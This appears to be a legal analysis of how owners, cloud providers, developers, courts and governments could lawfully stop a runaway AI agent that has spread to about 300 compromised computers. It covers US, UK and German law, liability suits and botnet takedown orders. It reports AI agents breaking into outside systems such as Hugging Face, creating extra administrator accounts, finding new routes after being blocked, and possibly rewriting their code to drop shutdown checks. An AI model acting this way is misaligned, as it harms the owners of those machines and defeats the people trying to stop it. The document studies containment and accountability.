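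Where judges allow a necessity defence, the defendant normally has to show that the harm was imminent, that the act could be expected to prevent it, and that there was no reasonable legal alternative. A rescuer usually has an alternative, such as calling the owner, the hosting company or the police. It would also be hard to show that cleaning one host prevented much harm if 299 others were still compromised. The defence would be more plausible if the agent were about to disrupt a hospital from that machine and the rescuer could not reach anyone by phone.

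German law is somewhat more favourable to a rescuer. Section 34 of the criminal code provides a general necessity defence that expressly covers threats to property as well as life. There must be no other way to avert the danger, and the interest saved must substantially outweigh the one harmed. The nearest English defence, duress of circumstances, generally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

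Defence of property is hard to apply to a rescuer's intrusion because it normally justifies reasonable force against a wrongdoer, and the owner of a compromised host is another victim. A company under attack from the host could argue that it was protecting its own systems, but it can usually block the host's traffic at its own network without entering the host.

### Four acts on one host

Suppose one of the 180 American hosts is a server at a dental practice that is closed for the weekend. On Saturday, a security researcher with no connection to the practice discovers that the agent is using the server. The table gives the likely legal result if the researcher acts without permission, both for this server and for a similar machine in Britain or Germany.

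| Act | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Clear or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the host | Probably lawful if light | Risky | Probably lawful | Disputed |
| Logging in with credentials the agent left | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Clear |
| Sending the agent a stop command | Depends on the route and on the meaning of "damage" | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful unless necessity applies | Disputed |
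| Deleting the agent's files | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful unless necessity applies | Clear, apart from necessity |

Scanning a server means sending it requests to see which services respond. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia found that a scan had not caused damage under the CFAA. An ordinary scan also does not bypass a password. But Raghavan and colleagues warn that probing networks without authority over them could violate the CFAA. In Britain, the government's plan to create a defence specifically for scanning suggests that scanning currently carries legal risk there.

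Logging in is much more clearly unlawful. A password requirement is the standard example of a gate, and an agent that stole or created a password has no right to pass it on. The closest thing to a helpful precedent is *United States v. Heckenkamp* (2007). To protect the university's mail server, a University of Wisconsin investigator remotely logged in to a student's computer with a name and password found earlier in the investigation. He looked around for about 15 minutes and changed nothing, and the Ninth Circuit allowed the evidence. But the court was applying the constitutional limits on searches, not the CFAA, and the computer was connected to the university's own network. The researcher in the example would do better to send the credentials to the practice or the FBI. That should not count as trafficking in passwords under the CFAA, because the offence requires an intent to defraud.

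The stop command is the hardest of the four to assess. If the researcher has to log in to send it, the login is already an offence. If the agent reads instructions from a public page, the researcher could post the command there without entering the dental practice's server, but might still commit the offence of sending a command that intentionally causes damage. Stopping the agent impairs the availability of "a program", and the definition of damage makes no exception for programs the owner never wanted. But a federal court in New York has interpreted damage to include making a computer respond to commands other than its owner's. On that view, the agent caused the damage, and stopping it partly repairs the machine. A command that also stopped the practice's appointment system would be much harder to defend.

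Deleting the files normally requires access to the server, so it is unlawful for the same reason as logging in. The researcher could still argue that removing an intruder's program repairs the computer. That argument could affect the sentence, because it bears on whether the researcher also committed the more serious damage offence. The argument would be weaker if the researcher deleted the wrong file, or if the agent had stored its files among the patients' records.

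## What machine owners and their providers may do at once

If the researcher who found the agent on the dental practice's server can reach the practice's owner, most of the legal difficulty disappears. The owner may unplug the server, change the passwords, delete the agent's files and let someone in to help, without asking a court or the police. This can take minutes, but it deals with only one machine at a time, and somebody has to find the owner first.

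The Justice Department's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018), a guide aimed mainly at smaller organisations, lists ways to limit the damage. Owners can isolate part of their network, close the ports (numbered entry points for traffic) that the intruder uses, or stop their system from replying to the intruder's address. They can also leave the access open for a while to trace the intrusion's source and see how far it has spread. Leaving it open is riskier with an agent, because an agent may do a great deal in a few hours.

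If the model runs elsewhere (arrangements A and B), cutting the network connection stops the agent on that server, although programs it left behind keep running. If the server holds its own copy of the model (arrangement C), the agent can carry on offline and might delete files. The owner would then need to cut the power, which erases the contents of memory. On a rented virtual server, the owner can often save a snapshot of the disk and memory first.

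The owner also has to revoke every credential the agent could have copied. Changing a password may not end open sessions, so the owner should close those too, preferably from a different device. The guide, as Mondaq summarises it, warns victims against discussing their response over a compromised system. An agent that can read the practice's email could find out when the technician is coming.

### Whose consent counts

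A useful consent specifies who may enter which machines and accounts, what they may do there, and until when. The dental practice might allow a security firm, until Monday evening, to record the server's traffic, copy its logs and remove the agent's programs. If the firm could see patient records while doing this, American health privacy rules would normally also require a contract on how it handles them.

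If the computer is leased, a rescuer should probably get permission from the customer who is leasing it, because the leasing company's permission alone may not be enough. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought cases against rent-to-own shops that had spied on customers through rented computers. The agency treated the spying as unlawful even though the shops still owned the computers.

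Most American case law on shared machines concerns constitutional limits on police searches, so it is only a rough guide to the CFAA. In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a woman could consent to a search of a computer she shared, but not of her housemate's password-protected files. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the Ninth Circuit accepted an employer's consent to a search of an employee's office computer. For a company laptop, the rescuer should therefore ask the company. If the employee owns the laptop, the employee's consent matters more, though the employer can still shut off its own accounts on that laptop.

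For cloud accounts, the platform may also have to agree, as in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes Amazon's more recent suit against Perplexity, whose AI browser logged in to Amazon accounts with passwords customers had willingly supplied. Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Until that court decides, a careful rescuer would ask both the customer and the cloud company.

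An agent that controls the owner's email could also answer the request for consent itself. A rescuer who believed a convincing fake probably wouldn't have the intent to enter without permission that a CFAA violation requires, but calling the owner is safer.

### What each provider can shut off

Providers can often act without the owner because their contracts allow it. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for example, lets it suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to any third party. Amazon could therefore stop a rented server that was attacking someone else.

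A provider doesn't need to read what is on a server to stop it. To examine the agent's messages in transit, the provider would need the Wiretap Act's exception for protecting its own rights or property, which is a weaker basis if it only wants to help a stranger's network. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) also lets providers record that a communication took place, but not what it said, to protect themselves or their users from unlawful use. Such records from the three hijacked accounts might reveal the addresses of the 20 hosts that nobody has located.

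The provider may not be free to give those addresses to the police. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2702, it may voluntarily give the government a customer's messages and records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An agent loose in a hospital's network could meet that test, but one copying a dentist's appointment book probably would not. Other exceptions apply if the customer consents or the provider needs to protect its own rights or property. The same statute lets the provider give records without content, such as connection addresses, to a private company even when there is no emergency. The sharing rules in the 2015 Act reduce this mismatch between what the provider may give the government and what it may give a private company.

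Internet providers see less than cloud companies, but they can reach machines in homes and small offices. Their terms usually let them disconnect a customer whose computer is attacking others, though some providers instead limit the connection to a page of clean-up instructions. European Union rules generally forbid internet providers to block traffic, except to protect the security of the network and users' equipment. German law requires providers to warn customers whose machines are causing disruption, which would help with some of the 70 German hosts.

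Domain registrars, the companies that register web addresses, have a duty to act. Since April 2024, their contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, have required them to stop or disrupt abuse promptly once they have actionable evidence of it. Abuse means malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting users to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. ICANN's guidance describes a botnet as controlled by a remote administrator. A runaway agent may have no such administrator, so it would be better to report malware than a botnet. The duty covers domains with endings such as .com but not national ones such as .de or .jp.

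Suspending a domain removes only the name, so a compromised host that has stored the command server's numeric address can still connect. If the agent passes its instructions through an ordinary cloud account, as in the running example, there may be no separate domain to suspend. The registrar would then have to suspend the cloud company's own domain, which would also cut off all its other customers.

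A company that sells access to a model can stop inference for an agent in arrangement B as soon as it knows which account the agent is using. If the agent stole an access key, the company can cancel the key without closing the victim's account. Finding the accounts takes longer. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 spying campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. An agent might switch to another company's model in that time.

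### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act gives American companies a clearer right to monitor an intruder than the Wiretap Act's exceptions do. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a private entity may monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and other people's systems with their written consent, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". According to the Justice Department, this authorization overrides the Wiretap Act and any contrary state law. It does not cover monitoring for unrelated reasons, such as investigating an employee's misconduct.

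The Act also suits AI agents better than the computer trespasser exception, which applies to "a person". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its data, whoever or whatever carries it out. The definition excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service. It might therefore not cover an agent that had only bought access to a model under a false name, but it would cover one that had broken into 300 computers.

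A second power lets a company use "defensive measures" on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent. The term covers almost anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat. It excludes any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorized access to or substantially harms a system or data belonging to someone who has not consented. A security firm working for the dental practice could therefore delete the agent from the practice's server, but the Act would not let the firm delete it from the command server.

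Some tools that a company installs lawfully can later become unlawful. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of a canary token, which reports back when somebody opens a file. The token is lawful on the company's own network, but it might violate the CFAA if an intruder takes the file and the token keeps reporting from the intruder's computer.

The protection against lawsuits is narrower than the permission to act, because it covers monitoring but not operating defensive measures (WilmerHale, *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire*, 2025). If the security firm deleted the practice's appointment system by mistake, the practice could still sue.

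As of 5 December 2026 the Act is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It lapsed when its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, was restored on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days early in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) describes a string of short-term renewals and occasional lapses. The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but companies could not have counted on that during the gaps. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry from 30 September 2026 to 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

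The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

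If the Act lapses again, actions taken before the expiry remain covered under the U.S. Code's *Effective period*. A firm that monitored the agent on a client's server from 9 to 15 December would need another legal basis for the last four days. The client's consent would usually satisfy the federal Wiretap Act, but some states require consent from every party to a communication, a rule that is hard to apply when one party is an AI agent. Owners could still disconnect their own machines, because that right does not depend on the Act.

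### Where this approach breaks down

Many owners are hard to reach because an outsider usually sees only a machine's IP address. The warning then has to go through the provider, which knows whose address it is. Even Anthropic, which knew the names of the three organisations its models had entered, was at first unable to reach one of them.

If providers warned the owners of all 280 located hosts and 90 percent of them cleaned their machines within a week, 28 of those hosts would remain uncleaned, plus the 20 that nobody has found. In arrangement C, if all 48 held working copies and the number of copies doubled every three days, the agent would be back on 300 machines about eight days later.

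Cutting off a host can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the agent. A cloud company can usually stop one virtual machine without affecting others, but a network that blocks an IP address may block every website that shares it. Raghavan and colleagues warn that an outside operation against one virtual machine may affect the physical hardware it shares with other customers.

Wiping a machine is often the quickest way to clean it, but it destroys evidence. The Justice Department advises victims not to delete potentially relevant files, to record any changes they make, and to check that backups are clean before restoring them. If the holder of the Organization 1 account had noticed the agents' files and deleted them, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same agents.

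An agent may also respond to losing one host by moving to another, much as OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet after the company rebuilt its package server. Finding all the hosts first and cutting them off together would often be better. But waiting leaves the known victims exposed, and an owner who wants the agent out immediately has no general duty to wait until the other hosts are found.

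### The three hijacked accounts

Suppose the three hijacked accounts in the running example are all with one American cloud company. The first belongs to a design studio, whose owner answers the phone at 10:00 on Saturday. She replaces the password and access keys, closes the open sessions and gives a security firm written permission to copy the agent's files. By 11:00 the agent has lost that account. But if the other two accounts still work, the agent can use them to tell the hosts where to look for new instructions.

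The second account belongs to a student who cannot log in because the agent has changed the password and the recovery address. The company may need days to verify that he is the real customer. It can suspend the account in the meantime, because its power to do so depends on the risk and not on who is using the account. It should keep a copy of the contents as evidence and so that the student gets his files back.

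The third belongs to a delivery firm that runs its booking system in the same account. Suspending everything would stop the deliveries. The company could instead cancel the keys the agent is using and lock the folder that holds its instructions. It would also have to check for other ways in, such as extra administrator accounts like the ones OpenAI's models created.

The company would do best to save copies of all three accounts and then cut off the agent's access to all of them within the same minute. This would remove the known command channel for all 300 hosts, including the 20 that nobody can find. In arrangement A, the developer would still have to stop the model, which might be able to reach some hosts directly. If the accounts were with three different companies, each could cut off only its own customer, and a company that had not seen evidence itself might refuse to act on a Saturday.

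## What the developer may do and can be made to do

In the running example, closing the three cloud accounts removes the agent's known channel to the hosts, but the model is still running on the developer's servers. The developer can stop it there without anyone's permission, because the developer owns the model and either owns the servers or rents them under a contract that lets it end its own jobs. But the developer needs permission to clean the 300 outside machines, as any other outsider would.

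| Step | Permission the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Stop inference on servers it owns or rents | None |
| Revoke the agent's keys to the developer's own systems | None |
| Lock the weights so that staff cannot restart the model | None |
| Close a customer account through which an agent is calling the model | None, if its terms of service allow it |
| Cancel a credential that the agent stole elsewhere | The account holder's or the issuing service's |
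| Remove files the agent left in an outside account | The account holder's, and perhaps the service's |
| Delete the agent's programs from a compromised host | The owner's |
| Send a stop command to a program on a compromised host | Probably the owner's |

The developer needs no permission to stop a model that the public uses. Doing so cuts off every paying customer, though the terms of service normally allow this.

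Locking the weights is also safer than deleting them. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. The developer's logs may be the only record of which machines the agent entered.

If a developer left the agent running for another hour to see which hosts it contacts, it would be much harder to call the intrusion an accident, because the developer would be letting its agent use strangers' computers after its staff had found out. The owner of a compromised machine, by contrast, may watch an intruder this way on its own system.

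### Why launching the agent gives no right to clean up after it

The agent had no permission to enter the host computers, so its presence there gives the developer none. The developer may have to pay for the repair because it caused the problem, but that doesn't authorise it to do the repair itself.

American law on physical property has a similar limit. A person may sometimes enter a neighbour's land to retrieve belongings, but not if the belongings got there through that person's own fault. Courts have not accepted this rule as a defence to computer intrusion, and even if they did, it would not protect a developer whose carelessness let the agent out.

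The developer may be in a worse position than a volunteer. Before it discovers the intrusion, it can say that no employee knew about it. After that, if an engineer sends a command to delete files on a server they know belongs to, for example, a dental practice, they have deliberately accessed that server without permission, and the clean-up could be the first clearly intentional intrusion.

A developer could avoid this problem by publishing a removal tool for owners to run themselves, or by asking owners for written consent to run it for them. Robert Morris, who wrote the 1988 worm, tried something similar to the first option. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

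### What a built-in stop command would change

A developer could add a shutdown mechanism to the agent's software before launch. This adds little in arrangement A, since stopping inference already halts the agent. It matters more in arrangement C, where the software and the weights are on outside machines.

The obvious design is a program that quits when the developer sends it a certain signal. Sending that signal to a compromised host raises the same unsettled question about "damage" as a researcher's stop command. Customers who run the developer's agents on their own computers could agree to it in their contracts, but the owners of compromised hosts usually have no contract with the developer.

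A safer design makes the agent request permission from the developer's server at regular intervals, such as every ten minutes, and quit if it receives no answer. The developer can then stop every copy by switching off that server, without sending anything to anyone's machine. This wouldn't excuse the original intrusion or remove the agent's files, but it would avoid a second unauthorised entry.

Neither design is reliable against a capable agent. The check is in the software around the model, not in the weights, so an agent that writes new software for its copies can leave the check out. In Palisade's experiments, other companies' models also installed copies of Qwen, and a stop command in the original agent would not have affected those copies.

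### The dispute over criminal liability

If the developer stops its agent late or not at all, prosecutors might consider criminal charges. Alston & Bird observe that a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems through an unknown flaw would have committed a crime, but that the question is harder when software does it unprompted.

A Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September 2026, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident. He said the result would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

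But replacing the agent with an employee adds the missing intent to break in. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and that AI does not have intent in the conventional sense. Ohm appears to accept that this is a problem, since 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports Ohm's view that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for an agent's hacking when no human intended it.

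*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section: "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." The department's guidance tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company had tried to keep them off the internet.

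Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju said, a company that had another would be acting knowingly.

This argument probably goes too far. Criminal law would usually treat a developer that knows only that its agents sometimes escape as reckless, rather than as knowing that one is inside a particular company's server. The argument is stronger against a developer that sees its agent on someone else's machine and lets it continue. It could also apply to one that deliberately avoids looking, since federal courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. OpenAI's staff noticed some forbidden internet access in May and the agents' message board in June, but there is no public evidence that they knew before 20 July that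 the agents had entered Hugging Face.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a developer could be charged under the CFAA despite the lack of intent. One of the Act's damage offences requires only that the person was reckless about the damage, and the paper argues that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could be reckless.

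However, the same offence applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and recklessness about the damage doesn't replace that intent. The two cases that Cohen and colleagues rely on don't solve this problem. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, though he didn't mean it to crash them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker chose to send its customers' cars the software update that allegedly damaged them. Both cases would be better precedents against a developer that deliberately released an agent to attack outside systems.

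An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order may lead to more investigations, but it cannot remove the statute's intent requirement. That requirement could also make it harder to get a search warrant based on the agent's intrusion.

### Negligence and the California law on autonomous AI

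Owners who sue for negligence have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to break in. In a suit over the Hugging Face attack, the plaintiff would probably start with OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue after an alert.

The loss may be harder to establish than the carelessness. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected claims from businesses that lost income because of a large gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. The dental practice in the running example might face the same objection if its only losses were cancelled appointments and a technician's bill. It would have a better claim if the court treated altered patient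 records as damaged property.

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Developers can still dispute causation, or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

The section should help most in negligence cases, where the developer's lack of intent doesn't matter. It helps less with a claim under California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Because it covers causing access, section 502 may fit a developer better than the CFAA does. But the plaintiff still has to prove knowledge, and removing a defence doesn't prove it.

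### *LASST v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit filed on 29 September 2026 may test both provisions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. LASST argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI, and "is thus responsible", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

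LASST addresses the knowledge requirement by alleging that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It points out that OpenAI disabled the agents' safeguards and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Those choices are good evidence of carelessness, but it is much less certain that they show anyone knew, or avoided learning, that agents were entering other companies' systems.

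LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. Only the owner or lessee of an affected computer or its data can bring a civil claim directly under section 502, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices but requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The theory is plausible, because California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis in 2023.

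LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation or causing such access, and from unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

If LASST won, the first part of the injunction would mostly forbid what is already illegal. It would still be useful because OpenAI could be held in contempt for breaking it, and a judge can deal with contempt faster than with a new lawsuit. But because of the word "knowingly", an agent nobody had noticed might not violate it. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the industry to change how it develops AI, which is a longer-term aim than stopping an agent that is already loose. LASST sued 80 days after the agents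 entered Hugging Face, and OpenAI had shut them down by then.

### Attorneys general and Congress

State attorneys general can usually demand documents before deciding whether to sue. They don't have to show that they lost anything themselves, so they can avoid LASST's problem with standing.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Lotz reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. There is no public report that the court has granted the order. It would go far beyond switching off one agent, and judges are usually reluctant to grant an injunction much broader than the harm at issue.

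In Congress, the main proposal on liability is the AI Agent Accountability Act, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA in three ways, as 葉 describes them:

- An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
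- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The rule for developers would largely close the gap that Bailey describes. After the 2026 incidents, few leading developers could say they had no reason to know their agents could hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. "Should have known" is a low standard for a crime, and companies would surely object. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

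Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, partly because laws such as the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. The bill also faces political resistance. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill does not appear to have advanced since October, and it will lapse if it has not become law by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

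Two other bills deal with civil suits. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI system to sue its developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This could help the owner of a compromised host, who has usually never bought anything from the developer. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product-liability claims over them (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Neither bill appears to have passed.

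These forms of liability may encourage a developer to build better safeguards or to act quickly when it finds a problem, but none of them gives anyone a quick way to make it act. Two orders have restrained an AI company directly, though neither involved a runaway agent.

### The injunction against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the AI assistant in Perplexity's browser. A federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

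The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The judges held that Perplexity had probably not violated the CFAA, because the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Every request to Amazon came from the user's browser, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court rejected the California computer crime claim for the same reason.

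Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case has gone back to the trial court, where Amazon may still pursue it.

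A developer with a runaway agent would find it hard to use this ruling as a defence. The judges relied on the assistant needing direction from its user and being one that "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had no outside user. If an agent is a tool, its most obvious user in a test is the company running the test. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns developers that courts may decide differently where an agent contacts outside servers directly. The Ninth Circuit also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which includes negligence.

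The ruling slightly changes the advice for rescuing the three hijacked accounts. A customer who runs a clean-up tool in their own browser is probably the one accessing the account, even if a security firm made the tool. A firm that logs in from its own servers looks more like Power Ventures, so it should still ask both the customer and the cloud company for permission.

The March injunction is a limited model for an emergency stop. A judge was willing to order an AI company to keep its agent away from a particular website, but Amazon knew whose agent it was and could describe exactly what it wanted stopped. An order protecting Amazon would not have protected the agent's next target. The injunction also took four months, which is far too long in an emergency, although courts can issue temporary orders much faster.

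The Ninth Circuit also thought the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The developer of an agent that has broken into 300 computers could hardly argue that stopping it would impair consumer choice, but it might argue that an order covering its whole model would needlessly limit the technology's development.

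### The export-control directive

The federal government got a much faster result on Friday 12 June 2026. That afternoon, Anthropic received the government's directive to keep foreign nationals from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By 10:36 that evening, AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) had reported that both were offline.

The directive covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

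Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concern. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

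The episode shows that a developer can cut customers off from a widely used model within hours, and that the government can make it do so without first going to court. The directive restricted who could use the models, so the episode doesn't show that the government may order a company to stop inference altogether. If OpenAI had received a similar directive in July, it would have had to keep foreign nationals from using its research model, but American employees could probably have kept running the test, and the agents could have stayed inside Hugging Face.

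It is also uncertain whether the directive would have survived a legal challenge. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented". The government withdrew them after 18 days, and there is no public report of a court ruling on them. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear process set out in law.

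The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would create a more direct power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives a maximum penalty of $20 million per violation, which might not deter the largest developers. The bill does not appear to have become law.

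Such an order would work best in arrangement A. The department would have to know which company to send it to, and in July nobody knew that until OpenAI had begun stopping the test. The Act would have helped sooner only if OpenAI had reported its earlier alerts, but in June its responders did not think the test needed to stop.

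## Civil court orders against the infrastructure

A victim that doesn't know whose agent is attacking it may still be able to get a court order disabling the servers and domains the agent depends on. Private companies, mainly Microsoft, have used such orders against botnets since 2010. The company sues the unknown operators, and the judge orders the businesses that host the command servers or register their domains to cut the servers off, usually before the operators hear about the case. Raghavan and colleagues rate these suits as low-risk, unlike technical attacks on the same servers.

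### Waledac, step by step

The Waledac botnet could send an estimated 1.5 billion spam emails a day. After months of investigation, Microsoft had identified 277 domains from which infected computers got their instructions. On 22 February 2010 it sued in a federal court in Virginia, the home state of VeriSign, which runs the central registry for .com addresses.

Microsoft needed legal claims based on harm to itself, not just to the public. Hiller (2015), in *Civil Cyberconflict*, describes a long list, of which three mattered most later:

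- The CFAA lets a victim with at least $5,000 of loss ask for an injunction.
- Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's belongings, covered the spam and the unauthorised use of Microsoft's computers.
- The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, covered spam and fake security software that carried Microsoft's name.

The Lanham Act also allows judges to order the surprise seizure of counterfeit goods and the equipment used to make them. Microsoft used this provision in 2011 against the Rustock botnet. Rustock's infected computers contacted particular servers, so taking away its domains would not have been enough. US marshals, accompanied by Microsoft's experts, seized the servers. By one count, Rustock's spam fell from over a thousand messages a second to one or two.

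Microsoft did not know who ran Waledac, so it sued "John Does 1–27", placeholders for the people who had registered the domains. American courts allow this while the plaintiff tries to identify the real defendants.

Normally the defendants would then have had a chance to oppose the request. Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a temporary restraining order without notice if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard, and if the plaintiff's lawyer explains in writing why the court should not require notice. Microsoft argued that the operators would move the botnet and destroy evidence if warned. The judge granted the order the day Microsoft filed suit, according to the ABA Journal. Such an order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a longer injunction requires notice.

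The order also had to bind VeriSign, which had done nothing wrong, although injunctions normally bind only defendants and people working with them. In the Rustock case the judge asked what authority the court had over outsiders, and Microsoft cited the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Courts had already used it to make telephone companies help with wiretaps. The Rustock order came four weeks after the complaint, so a judge's doubts can delay even an emergency request.

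VeriSign took the Waledac domains offline within 48 hours. Microsoft and outside researchers also disrupted a second channel, through which infected computers passed instructions directly to one another.

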